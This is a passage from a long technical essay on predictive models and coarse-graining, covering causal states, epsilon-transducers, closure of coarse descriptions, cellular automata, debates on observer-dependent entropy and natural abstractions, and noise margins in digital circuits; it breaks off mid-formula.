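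Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no way of grouping histories predicts better than the causal states, because the causal states give the same probabilities for the future as the complete history. They also proved that any grouping that predicts equally well has at least as much entropy, and that one with equal entropy must match the causal states, except on histories with zero probability. The causal states are therefore the coarsest partition of histories that keeps all the information about the future.

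Suppose a rival grouping puts histories from two causal states into one group. The lamp will be lit in the next second with probability 0.9 after half of these histories and 0.1 after the other half. An observer who keeps the two halves apart has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, while one who remembers only the mixed group has to predict 0.5 and has a full bit. Mixing different distributions always raises the uncertainty above the average of the separate ones. So if a rival grouping predicts as well as the causal states, each of its groups must lie inside a single causal state. It can differ from the causal states only by splitting them, which takes more memory without improving any prediction.

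This result concerns futures of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that a coarser grouping may be just as good for predicting only a few steps ahead. To predict just the next press of the every-fourth-press box, the user only needs to know whether the lamp is one press away from lighting. But if it isn't, she can't tell whether the press after that will light it.

The proofs also assume that the observer knows the exact probabilities and that these don't change over time. Real observers have to estimate them. Shalizi and Moore report in *What Is a Macrostate?* that some algorithms find the correct causal states under mild statistical assumptions, given enough data. An agent could therefore find the smallest predictive model without ever having the large one.

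Shalizi and Moore also connect causal states to the microstates of a physical system. Each observation is compatible with some set of microstates, and a sequence of observations with a smaller set. An observer who sorts histories into causal states is therefore also sorting microstates, even though she never sees one. Sometimes the present observation is enough to identify the causal state, as with the lamp that shows odd and even counts. Shalizi and Moore give the example of a gas near equilibrium, whose causal state can be identified from its current pressure, volume and temperature. The causal states of the every-fourth-press lamp, however, are finer than anything the user can see at one moment.

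### The memory a predictor keeps and the information it gains

The statistical complexity of a process, *C*, is the entropy of its causal states. It measures how much a perfect predictor has to remember, on average. If someone presses the button of the every-fourth-press box once a second, its four causal states are equally common, so *C* is 2 bits. The lamp with even stretches is in one of its causal states two-thirds of the time and in the other one-third, which gives 0.918 bits. (A predictor of a single lamp still needs a whole bit. The lower figure is the average for someone who tracks many such lamps and compresses the records together.)

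Excess entropy, *E*, is the mutual information between the past and the future, or the number of bits by which knowing the whole past reduces uncertainty about the whole future.

*E* and *C* are sometimes equal. For a pattern that repeats every *p* steps, both are log₂ *p*. For a series of coin tosses both are zero: there is nothing to remember, because the past does not help at all. In general, though, *C* can be larger than *E*. The causal state contains everything the past reveals about the future, so

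*E* = *C* − *H*(causal state | future)

The last term is how uncertain someone would still be about the present causal state after seeing the entire future. If the future doesn't fully reveal the state, the predictor has to store more information than it gains about the future.

*Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) works through the Golden Mean Process as an example. In lamp form, a lit second always follows a dark one, and the second after a lit one is equally likely to be lit or dark. The two causal states are "lit now" and "dark now", with probabilities of two-thirds and one-third, so *C* is again 0.918 bits.

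Now suppose that someone sees only what happens afterwards. If the next second is dark, the lamp must be lit now. If the next second is lit, which happens two-thirds of the time, the lamp is equally likely to be lit or dark now. Later observations don't help, because the process then continues the same way in both cases. The remaining uncertainty is two-thirds of a bit, so *E* is only 0.252 bits. The predictor must remember whether the lamp is lit or dark, because the next second is certain to be lit if the lamp is dark now but has only an even chance of being lit otherwise. Someone who sees only that the next second is lit can't tell which case produced it.

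The lamp with even stretches has the same statistical complexity but no such gap. Its observer can count the lit seconds before the next dark one, and the count is odd if the lamp was halfway through a pair and even if it was not. The future therefore determines the causal state completely, and *E* is also 0.918 bits.

*How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (2011) calls the difference between *C* and *E* a process's crypticity, and *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) describes it as an overhead that prediction requires. *C* is the relevant measure of how small a model can be, because *E* can understate the memory needed for prediction.

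### Devices that someone acts on

Unlike the flickering lamps, a laptop responds to its user. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, developed a theory that covers both input and chance so that AI agents could be tested in simulation with less computation. A simple robot interacts with the world only through its actions and their outcomes. A simulation for testing it could in principle include the quantum dynamics of the whole planet, but the robot might not be able to distinguish that simulation from a much smaller one.

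The analysis starts from the interface, which gives the probability of each sequence of outcomes for each sequence of actions. For the box, the actions might be "press" and "wait" and the outcomes "lit" and "dark". An interface does not describe internal parts such as counters or wiring. The results apply to interfaces in which outcomes do not depend on the agent's later actions.

A world model adds a hidden state at each step. Given the present state and action, earlier events must add no information about the present outcome. Future actions must not influence present or past states.

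A transducer is a world model that can run one step at a time. It consists of a starting distribution over states and a rule

κ(*y*, *s*′ | *a*, *s*)

which gives the probability of outcome *y* and next state *s*′ when the present state is *s* and the agent takes action *a*. The box's counter is a transducer in which each of these probabilities is 0 or 1.

Every such interface has at least one transducer, because a transducer can use the whole history as its state. Rosas and colleagues compare this model to Funes, the Jorge Luis Borges character who cannot forget anything. They shrink it by merging states that give each outcome the same probability under every action and then have the same chances of moving to each merged group.

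When the states are histories, this merging produces the ε-transducer, which Barnett and Crutchfield had introduced. Two histories of actions and outcomes are merged if they give the same probabilities for all future outcomes under every future sequence of actions. This is the most general form of predictive equivalence, and it covers both the deterministic box and the lamps that run by themselves.

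Rosas and colleagues proved that the ε-transducer is the smallest predictive model of an interface. They call a model predictive if its state contains no information about future outcomes beyond what past actions and outcomes supply. The box's counter doesn't meet this condition for a stranger who has just picked up the box, because anyone who could read the counter would know when the lamp will next light, and the stranger has no history from which to work that out.

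Suppose she has the every-fourth-press box and finds the lamp dark. The count might be one, two or three presses past the last lighting. If she presses once and the lamp stays dark, two possibilities remain. If it stays dark after another press, only one remains, and the next press will light the lamp. A model of what she can predict therefore needs two states in addition to the four merged counts, one for when three counts are possible and one for when two are. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls states like these transient, because the model passes through them while the observer works out which state the process is in and never returns to them.

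The proof resembles the one for causal states. In a predictive model, a state must give the same predictions as every history that can lead to it. All histories that lead to the same state are therefore equivalent, so each state belongs to a single class of the ε-transducer. Merging states with equal predictions leaves exactly those classes.

Merging the equivalent states in any two predictive models of the same interface therefore produces the same model. One user might imagine an electronic counter inside the box and another a toothed wheel, but if both predict perfectly, they must track the same distinctions.

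To show how much smaller a model can be, Rosas and colleagues describe a robot that handles a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. The deck has 13! arrangements, or about 6 billion. They suggest that the robot needs to track only how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states.

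Those two numbers are enough to predict the next card on the first pass through the deck. But after 13 moves the colours repeat in the same order, so a model that predicts futures of every length has to store that order too. It then needs up to about 16,000 states, or 14 bits. This is still much less than the 33 bits for the full arrangement, because the model doesn't need to store any differences between cards of the same colour.

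### Why imitating a device can take less memory than tracking it

The ε-transducer is the smallest model that an observer can keep synchronized with a device by watching its inputs and outputs. A model that only has to reproduce the device's behaviour with the right probabilities can be smaller.

A box has a lamp and a hidden switch, and a fair coin toss decides what happens each second. When the switch is down, the lamp lights whatever the coin shows, and heads also moves the switch up. When the switch is up, heads lights the lamp and leaves the switch up, while tails leaves the lamp dark and moves the switch down. A programmer could imitate the box by storing the switch's position and tossing coins. The two positions are equally common, so storing the position takes one bit.

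An observer who sees only the lamp can be sure of the switch's position only just after a dark second, when it is down. After *n* lit seconds in a row, the probability that it is up is *n*/(*n* + 1), so the chance that the next second will be dark is *n*/(2(*n* + 1)). For *n* = 0, 1, 2, 3, this chance is 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8. It is different for every *n*, so each *n* is a separate causal state, and there are infinitely many. Long lit stretches are rare, so the statistical complexity is only about 2.7 bits, but tracking the box still takes nearly three times as much memory as imitating it.

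The imitation needs less memory because its switch always has a definite position, which the program never has to infer from the lamp. The observer has to store the strength of her evidence about the switch, which can take many more values than the switch has positions. Rosas and colleagues note that a finite model can have an ε-transducer with infinitely many states, which may form fractal patterns.

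*What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* treats predicting a process as equivalent to reproducing it, and so defines statistical complexity as the least information needed to reproduce the process. The box with the hidden switch is a counterexample, since one bit is enough to reproduce it but not to predict it. Someone who wants to predict a real device is usually in the observer's position, so causal states measure the memory she needs. A designer who only needs a convincing simulation can look for a smaller model.

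Merging equivalent states doesn't always find the smallest simulation. It removes a state only if another state makes identical predictions, but a state can also be redundant because its predictions are a weighted average of other states' predictions. Suppose state Z gives every sequence of future outcomes a probability midway between those given by X and Y. Whenever the simulation would move to Z, it can toss a coin and move to X or Y instead, without changing the probability of any sequence of outcomes. But an observer doesn't see the coin, so she can no longer tell from past events which state the model is in, and the model is no longer predictive.

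Some blends require a negative weight, such as X plus Y minus W, and a negative weight can't be a probability. Rosas and colleagues allow such weights in what they call generalised transducers, where the weights add up to 1 and still yield an ordinary probability for every sequence of outcomes. Standard linear algebra can then always reduce a finite model to the fewest possible states. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that does this for ordinary transducers.

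However, a generalised transducer is hard to interpret. Nobody can run it by drawing one state after another, and its states don't correspond to conditions the device might be in. Rosas and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. They recommend generalised transducers to designers who want the most compact model, and the ε-transducer to those who want to study what an agent could learn through its interface.

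Efficiency here is measured by the number of states, which is not quite the same as working memory. A program that runs an ordinary transducer stores only the label of its current state, while one that runs a generalised transducer has to keep the whole list of weights from step to step, perhaps at 64 bits each. For a small device like the box, storing the weights could easily use more memory than having fewer states saves.

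### What an exact model of a laptop would have to keep

For a laptop, the size of the smallest exact model depends heavily on which inputs and outputs count. If every sequence of key presses counts, two laptops whose files differ by a single letter are not equivalent, because some sequence would open the file and display that letter. The model would then have to include almost everything the user could call up. If the drive is full, that could take as many bits as the drive can store. This is far fewer than the laptop's microstate needs, but far more than the few lines the user relies on.

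Her model is so small partly because she uses it to predict much less. If the only inputs are letter keys in an open editor, and the only output is the next letter to appear, the stored files and most of the software don't matter. She needs to know little more than whether caps lock is on. She also accepts some error, because she doesn't try to work out the exact probability that the J key will stick, which a causal state would have to specify.

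## When a coarse description follows rules of its own

The laptop user starts with a few quantities that interest her, such as which program is open and whether caps lock is on, and predicts their next values from their present ones. She never lists the machine's internal states to merge the ones that behave alike. Her coarse description is closed if the details it leaves out would not have improved her predictions. Whether a description is closed depends on both the system and the quantities she picks.

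### Checking a small example by hand

A hypothetical machine has four internal states and makes one random move every second. The probabilities for the next move depend only on the present state, so the machine is a Markov chain. A lamp on the outside is green in states 1 and 2 and red in states 3 and 4.

| Present state | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | Green next | Red next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
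| 1 (green) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 (green) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 (red) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 (red) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A green lamp doesn't show whether the machine is in state 1 or state 2, but this doesn't matter for predicting the next colour, because the chance of green next is 0.8 from either state. From either red state, the chance of green next is 0.3. The lamp's colour therefore follows a two-state chain of its own, with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), and knowing the machine's state as well as the current colour would never improve a prediction of later colours.

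Mathematicians call such a chain lumpable. A chain is lumpable exactly when, for any blocks A and B, every state in A has the same total chance of moving to B. The chances of moving to individual states in B may differ, as they do here, where state 1 sometimes leads to state 4 and state 2 never does.

Now suppose someone rewires state 4 so that it leads to state 1 half of the time and otherwise stays put. Its row becomes (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). The chance that green comes next is now 0.5 from state 4 but still 0.3 from state 3. Both states are red, so no rule based on the present colour alone can be right about both. In the long run the machine spends equal time in the two states, so the best single figure is 0.4, which is 0.1 too high for state 3 and 0.1 too low for state 4.

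Remembering past colours helps a little. State 3 often leads to state 4, but state 4 no longer leads to state 3, so the longer the lamp has been red, the more likely the machine is to be in state 4. An observer who has just seen the lamp turn from green to red should put the chance of green next at 0.35. If the lamp stays red, she should raise this to 0.41, then to 0.44, and so on towards 0.5. To get these probabilities exactly right from the colours alone, she has to count how many seconds the red has lasted, and that number has no upper limit. The full description has only four states, so leaving out detail can increase the memory needed for exact prediction.

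She could instead look inside and split red into states 3 and 4. But then she has to split green too, because state 1 can lead to either red state and state 2 only to state 3. An exact model of the lamp now has to track all four states, so rewiring one of them has undone the entire reduction in the number of states.

Ignoring the problem makes predictions only slightly worse, however. While the lamp is red, knowing which red state the machine is in lowers the uncertainty about the next colour from 0.97 bits to 0.94. Most users would accept that difference and keep the two-colour description.

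### Three kinds of closure

When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the spin of any electron in its transistors. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) start from this example in *Software in the natural world* and ask when other systems, such as gases and networks of neurons, have a level of description that is equally independent of lower-level details. They define three kinds of closure.

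A coarse description has informational closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the detailed past does. In terms of mutual information, the condition is

*I*(coarse past; coarse future) = *I*(detailed past; coarse future)

for futures of every length. The lamp on the original machine meets this condition, and the lamp on the rewired one does not.

Coarse histories can be grouped by what they predict about the coarse future, and these groups are the causal states of the coarse process. Detailed histories can also be grouped by what they predict about that same coarse future. The description has causal closure if the two groupings match one to one. Anyone can then steer the coarse future by setting coarse values, however the details realise them. This fails on the rewired machine, where turning the lamp red by putting the machine in state 3 leads to a different future from using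 state 4.

Computational closure holds if merging some causal states of the detailed process produces the causal states of the coarse process. A scientist could then get the coarse theory by simplifying the detailed theory, instead of building it from coarse data.

Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure always go together. This is a little surprising, because informational closure only compares amounts of information, while causal closure requires the structure of two models to match. They coincide because the smallest predictive model is unique. If coarse histories predict the coarse future as well as detailed ones do, sorting either kind of history by what it predicts must give that same model.

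They also proved that when the coarse value depends only on the present detailed state, as the lamp's colour does, each of these properties implies computational closure. The reverse is false. In a counterexample they adapted from earlier work, states 1 and 3 each lead to state 1 or 2 with equal chance, and states 2 and 4 each lead to state 3 or 4 with equal chance. With the same lamp as before and a random starting state, the colours look exactly like tosses of a fair coin. The coarse theory therefore has a single causal state. Merging all the detailed causal states produces it, so the lamp has computational closure. But someone who knew the internal state could predict the next colour with certainty.

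This counterexample also depends on how the machine starts. If it always starts in state 1, the next colour is always green, and the coin-toss theory fails at once. Probabilists call this weak lumpability, meaning that the coarse process behaves as a Markov chain only for certain starting distributions. The original lamp is strongly lumpable, a property that depends only on its table of moves. A third theorem shows that strongly lumpable groupings of a system's causal states give informational and causal closure, while weakly lumpable ones may give only computational closure.

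Rosas and colleagues work through the example of a gas model by Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest. The gas has *n* molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If *z* molecules are in the left chamber, their number falls by one with probability *qz*/*n*, rises by one with probability *q*(*n* − *z*)/*n*, and otherwise stays the same. Neither formula depends on which molecules are where, so this count is closed, and simulating it alone gives exactly the right probabilities. For 40 molecules, this replaces about a trillion arrangements with 41 possible counts, or 40 bits with fewer than 6. The closure depends on the molecules being interchangeable. If one molecule moved half as readily as the others, an exact prediction would have to track which chamber it was in.

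Closure alone is easy to achieve. A description that puts every state in one class is perfectly closed because its only value is always predictable, and a component that is pure noise is closed because no information helps predict it. Rosas and colleagues therefore also examine the causal states. A constant and a noise signal each have only one, so they count as the same trivial computation.

Later papers have extended or questioned parts of this scheme. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) treats lumpability as a local symmetry. On the original machine, for example, swapping state 1 for state 2 would not change any prediction about the lamp. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of how large-scale regularities arise in several sciences, illustrates causal closure with software. A programmer who changes the code reliably changes what the hardware does, whatever path each electron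 takes. According to the survey, it is unclear how the three closures relate to novelty, another common way to define emergence.

Merging everything into one state passes any test of consistency between levels. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) addresses this problem of trivial closure by also requiring the coarse description to improve on the detailed one in some stated respect. Liu and Zhang compared two networks of 450 nodes, each reduced to 9 communities. All three of their measures of cohesion rose in one network and fell in the other. Both reductions removed the same amount of detail, so that amount can't explain the difference.

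### A search through 256 simple worlds

A computer can check all the small coarse-grainings of an elementary cellular automaton, whereas in most physical systems nobody can check every possible coarse-graining. The automaton is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

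Stephen Wolfram, who studied these rules in the 1980s, found that some soon settle into a fixed or repeating pattern, while others keep producing patterns that look random or complicated. He conjectured that most of the complicated ones are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find the state after a million steps with much less work than running all million steps. He also suggested that irreducible systems are common in nature and that this explains why science has struggled with complex systems.

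Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), replied that this argument assumes a demand for perfect detail. Physicists usually want only coarse information, so the two of them tried to coarse-grain all 256 rules. Their procedure tests for the same property as the lamp example:

1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. Choose a projection *P*, which gives every possible block a coarse colour.
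3. For every pattern of three neighbouring blocks, run the rule for *N* steps and project the new middle block.
4. Check that patterns with the same three coarse colours always give the same result. If they do, these results define a coarse rule. If not, try another projection or another *N*.

In symbols, with *f* for the detailed rule and *g* for the coarse one,

*P*(*f*ᴺ(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)) = *g*(*P*(*x*₁), *P*(*x*₂), *P*(*x*₃))

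for all blocks *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. Running the detailed rule for *N* steps and then blurring must give the same picture as blurring first and running the coarse rule once.

Rule 146 is a good example because its patterns look random. It turns a cell black if the cell and both its neighbours are black, or if one neighbour is the only black cell of the three. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks follow rule 128, which makes a cell black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step before, so every black region shrinks steadily from its edges.

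A reader can verify this by working backwards. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So a block is all black after three steps exactly when it and its two neighbouring blocks were all black at the start.

The detail lost in this example differs from the thousand switches in the box with the lamp, which affected neither the lamp nor the counter. A change to one cell in a mixed block of rule 146 can spread through the detailed pattern without limit, but it never affects which blocks are solid black. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this sort of detail relevant because it matters to the original system, and reserve "irrelevant" for differences that the original dynamics erase. A coarse description can behave more simply than the original system only if it gives up relevant detail, since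 removing irrelevant detail leaves the system as complicated as before.

They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all of Wolfram's classes. The 16 they could not coarse-grain are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. In a longer study, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they suspected that limited computing power had caused the failures.

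The search is hard because the number of projections grows quickly with block size. Blocks of four cells allow 65,534 non-trivial projections onto two colours, and blocks of seven allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the search to larger blocks by abandoning a partly built projection as soon as it broke the equation. Run on an ordinary laptop, the algorithm found every two-colour coarse-graining from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. Of these, 56 were new, all with blocks of five or six cells. The search found none for the 16 rules that previously had no known coarse-graining, and nobody has a method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any size.

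The 240 successes are far more than chance would produce. With blocks of two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules onto two colours. A two-cell block has four possible patterns, so they tried the same with random four-colour automata, and only about one in 16 million worked. They think coarse-graining succeeds so often because the rule for large blocks is far from random. Its full table is enormous, but a short program can generate it by applying the original small rule repeatedly. In experiments with artificial rules, those with shorter descriptions were easier to coarse-grain. They conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale.

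Some coarse-grained predictions are correct but give very little information. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible, because it can imitate any computer. They coarse-grained it to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. In their scheme, a five-cell block counts as black only if its pattern is white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never generates that pattern, so no block is black after the start.

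Israeli and Goldenfeld's better example is a 14-colour automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, which can simulate every other cellular automaton. Albert and Culik left part of its rule table undefined, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by leaving the cell unchanged. They then found a four-colour coarse version in which every cell keeps its colour forever. This version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure but misses everything more complicated.

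A system can be irreducible in detail and still be easy to predict in some coarse respect. The evidence doesn't show that the easily predicted aspects are usually interesting. Rule 146 has a rich coarse description, but no one has proved the rule irreducible. For systems that have been proved irreducible, simpler coarse rules were found only for modest questions.

Rosas and colleagues use another of the 256 rules to illustrate quantities that never change. Under rule 150, a cell turns black if an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are black. If the row forms a ring, every cell influences exactly three cells, so the total number of black cells stays odd or stays even. This bit is closed, but as with the imaginary odd-or-even laptop, an observer has to check every part to find out its value. Closure guarantees that a coarse description will remain accurate once an observer has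 it, but obtaining it can still take a lot of work.

### Closed descriptions that still take a long time to run

Israeli and Goldenfeld found other coarse versions of rule 110 that remove only irrelevant detail. With blocks of six cells, 63 colours can represent the 64 possible blocks. With blocks of twelve, more than a quarter of the 4,096 patterns are unnecessary. These descriptions are closed and somewhat smaller, but they keep all of rule 110's long-run behaviour, so they are just as irreducible as the original. Finding their state after a million steps still takes about a million steps' worth of work.

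A laptop in the middle of a long calculation also has a closed description, made up of the program and the values of its variables. Unless the hardware fails, no fact about the atoms would improve that description. A person could know the program and every value and still have no idea what number will appear on the screen in an hour.

In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle that requires little memory but a lot of computing. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a certain number of about 600 digits, and repeats this roughly 80 trillion times. The solver only has to store the current remainder and a count of the steps so far, which take up less memory than a page of text. Yet Bernard Fabrot, a programmer who solved the puzzle in 2019, needed about three and a half years of computing. Rivest had a shortcut because he knew the two prime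 factors of the 600-digit number. No one has found a shortcut that works without the factors, or proved that none exists.

A coarse description therefore needs less memory but not necessarily fewer steps. It still takes far less work than simulating atoms, because each squaring involves countless atomic movements. A person with a faster computer can also run the same program and learn the answer before the laptop displays it.

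### Does the right grain belong to the world or to the observer?

An observer chose to watch the lamp's colour, but the wiring determined whether the colour alone was enough to predict later colours. Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether the observer's choice or the wiring matters more.

In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that a crystal's entropy depends on which of its properties an experimenter chooses to control. An experimenter who controls only temperature and pressure leaves more microstates open than one who also controls electric polarisation, so both are right to calculate different entropies for the same crystal.

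His most persuasive case came later, in *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992). He imagined two varieties of argon that no known process can tell apart. A chemist who mixes them sees no change and calculates no rise in entropy. Then a second chemist discovers a substance that dissolves only one of the varieties. She can use it to extract work from the mixing, up to about 3.4 kilojoules for a mole of each at room temperature, and she has to include one bit of entropy per atom in her calculation. The first chemist's predictions were still correct for every experiment he was able to do.

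Shalizi and Moore find this sort of view hard to reconcile with entropy's physical effects. If entropy only measured an observer's ignorance, they say, an ice cube would melt when somebody became sufficiently ignorant of it. Jaynes has a fair answer, at least for the position he took in 1965. Entropy in his sense depends on which quantities an experimenter controls. Once she has chosen temperature and pressure, the entropy is a definite function of them, and the ice melts regardless of what anyone knows about it. His account doesn't explain why temperature and pressure are such a good choice, when most possible sets of variables would predict nothing.

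Shalizi and Moore argue that the world doesn't impose a single level of description, but that observers aren't free to choose any level they like. A fluid, for example, has a thermodynamic description in terms of totals and averages, a hydrodynamic one in terms of local densities, and finer ones below that, and several of these are well tested. Observers start with what they can measure and care about. If past measurements improve their predictions, the present ones must be missing something, so they postulate a further variable and try to build an instrument to detect it. They can stop once past measurements no longer improve the predictions. For any starting set of observables, there is exactly one coarsest description at which this happens. On the rewired machine, an observer who starts with the lamp's colour and can look inside has to continue until she has separated all four states.

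One objection is that this makes the answer unique only after someone has chosen the observables. Many systems have several closed descriptions. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker who moves at random through a network of tightly knit communities. We can predict which community she is in without knowing her exact position, and if some communities are the same size, we can predict the size of her community without knowing which one it is. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found several valid projections for many of their rules. They still sided with Shalizi and Moore, because the system determines which projections are valid and the observer only chooses among them. Liu and Zhang point out that looking for the best coarse-graining removes only part of the observer's influence, because the observer must first choose the criterion for "best".

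The uniqueness result applies to exact prediction, which requires four states for the rewired machine. An observer who accepts a loss of 0.03 bits while the lamp is red needs only two, but the dynamics do not determine how much error she should accept.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that starts from the length of a description rather than from observables. He argued that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than the bit map, which lists every dot separately, whether or not anyone has discovered that description. One of his examples was black and white stripes with different amounts of random noise. If one dot in a hundred has the wrong colour, then by the entropy formula, listing the exceptions takes only 0.08 bits per dot, so describing the data as stripes gives a large saving. With one wrong dot in four,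 the exceptions take 0.81 bits per dot and there is still a small saving, but with half the dots wrong there is none.

Dennett's best argument that patterns can be real is that recognising them gives a practical advantage. In the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, small clusters of cells called gliders move diagonally across the grid. Someone who recognises gliders can predict their positions much faster than someone who works out every cell, and could win money by betting against that person. This advantage doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about whether gliders exist.

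But more than one grain can pass the test, so it cannot identify a single right one. Two people can find different patterns in the same data, each with its own rate of error, and both can benefit from using them. Dennett accepted this and denied that any further fact would show one of them to be right. A more serious difficulty is that a short description may take enormous work to use, like the one-line description of the simulated liquid that started from a regular grid. A defender of Dennett could reply that a pattern has to save effort as well as length, as gliders do. That seems right, but effort depends on what the predictor's computer is good at, so what counts as a pattern would again depend on the observer.

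John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment, argues most strongly that the world, rather than the observer, determines which details a coarse description should keep. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, most of the detail in an object has no effect on anything far away, and very different minds would choose to keep the little that does. He wants to know whether an AI system would think in terms that people recognise, but he means the claim to hold for any agent that learns about the same world.

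The main support for it comes from theorems by Wentworth and David Lorell about what they call natural latents. Take a cup of coffee that has stood long enough to have an even temperature, and divide it in two. A natural latent is a summary that meets two conditions:

- Given the summary, the details of one half say nothing more about the other half.
- Anyone can work out the summary from either half alone.

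Temperature nearly meets both conditions, except for the molecules at the dividing line. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a summary that meets both conditions exactly. Given Alice's summary, the two halves are independent. Bob can read his summary from either half, so his two readings must also be independent, given Alice's summary. But the readings always agree, and two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Bob's summary is therefore fixed once Alice's is known, and the same argument works in reverse. The two summaries must contain the same information, though they may express it in different units.

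The short proof assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the coffee's details and consider the same two parts, but nothing about how they think. Wentworth's side can reasonably answer that the choice of parts often doesn't matter, because any large piece of the coffee has the same temperature.

It also assumes that a natural latent exists, and there may not be one. Suppose two instruments each record yes or no and agree nine times out of ten. A summary that anyone could read from either record alone would have to be the same for both, even when they disagree, so it could never vary. But a constant summary can't account for their usual agreement, so no summary meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell showed that their theorem still holds approximately when the conditions nearly hold, but here the conditions are far from holding.

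The problem disappears if a hundred instruments respond independently to the same cause and each is usually right. Any fifty of them will then reveal the cause almost for certain, and the cause explains why they agree. So the hypothesis requires many parts of the world to each carry the same information. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued in a 2023 review that the theorems available at the time fell well short of the hypothesis and that few experiments had tested it. Later results on natural latents closed part of the mathematical gap. Experiments are still needed to find out how many everyday categories meet the conditions. The temperature of coffee plainly does, but it is much less clear that "an open document" would.

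## Why a laptop's behaviour hardly depends on its atoms

Temperature and pressure predict a gas's behaviour even though nobody arranged its molecules for that purpose. Laptop designers, by contrast, start with the coarse description they want, a pattern of 0s and 1s that changes by fixed rules, and then arrange matter so that the pattern follows those rules whatever the individual atoms are doing. Much of their work goes into suppressing small physical differences before they spread.

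### Turning voltages into bits

Inside a chip, 0s and 1s are voltages on wires, and a voltage can take any value in a continuous range. *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), MIT OpenCourseWare's notes for a lecture on computer hardware, begins with a machine that relies on the exact voltage. It processes a black-and-white picture, with 0 volts for black, 1 volt for white and intermediate voltages for greys. Some of its blocks copy the voltage, and others invert it, so that *V* becomes 1 − *V*. After an even number of inversions the picture should match the original, but it comes out slightly blurred.

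Each block adds a small error to the voltage. The resulting voltage is the correct one for a slightly different shade of grey, so later blocks can't detect the error, and the errors accumulate. If each block adds an independent random error of about 5 millivolts, the typical error after 100 blocks is about 50 millivolts.

A digital circuit gives up the greys. Any voltage in a low range counts as 0, any voltage in a high range counts as 1, and designers leave a gap between the ranges where the circuit doesn't have to do anything in particular. They also set stricter limits on the voltages a component sends than on those it must accept. The MIT notes work this out for an inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0:

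| | Counts as 0 | Counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages it may send | 0.5 V or less | 3.5 V or more |
| Voltages it must accept | 1 V or less | 3 V or more |

The sending and accepting limits differ by 0.5 volts in each column, which is the noise margin. Suppose an inverter sends a 0 at 0.5 volts, the worst value allowed, and interference adds 0.4 volts on the way. The next inverter receives 0.9 volts, still accepts it as a 0, and sends at least 3.5 volts. This removes the interference, so the error doesn't build up even in a chain of a thousand inverters. MIT (2023) teaches the rule that a digital device accepts "marginal inputs" and provides "unquestionable outputs".

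Restoring a signal requires amplification. The inverter's two output ranges are 3 volts apart, but its two input ranges are only 2 volts apart. As the input goes from 1 to 3 volts, the output therefore has to change by an average of at least 1.5 volts for each volt of input. A circuit made only of resistors can't do this, but a transistor can, using energy from the power supply. Outside this steep region the response is nearly flat, and according to course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, this flatness restores weak signals. If the output moves only a tenth as much as the input in the flat regions, a disturbance of 100 millivolts shrinks to 10 after one gate and to 1 after the next.

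The difference between a clean 0 and a noisy one persists as a slightly different pattern of heat in the chip, which almost never affects what the next gate does.

Engineers make an earlier simplification too. A circuits lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that they treat each component as a single lump with one voltage or current, so they don't have to calculate the electric and magnetic fields at every point inside it. Both coarse-grainings work only because engineers build circuits that suit them.

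### How wide a margin has to be

Noise often follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, whose width is measured by its standard deviation σ. An error occurs when the noise exceeds the margin *M* in the harmful direction, which has probability

*P* = ½ erfc(*M* / (σ√2))

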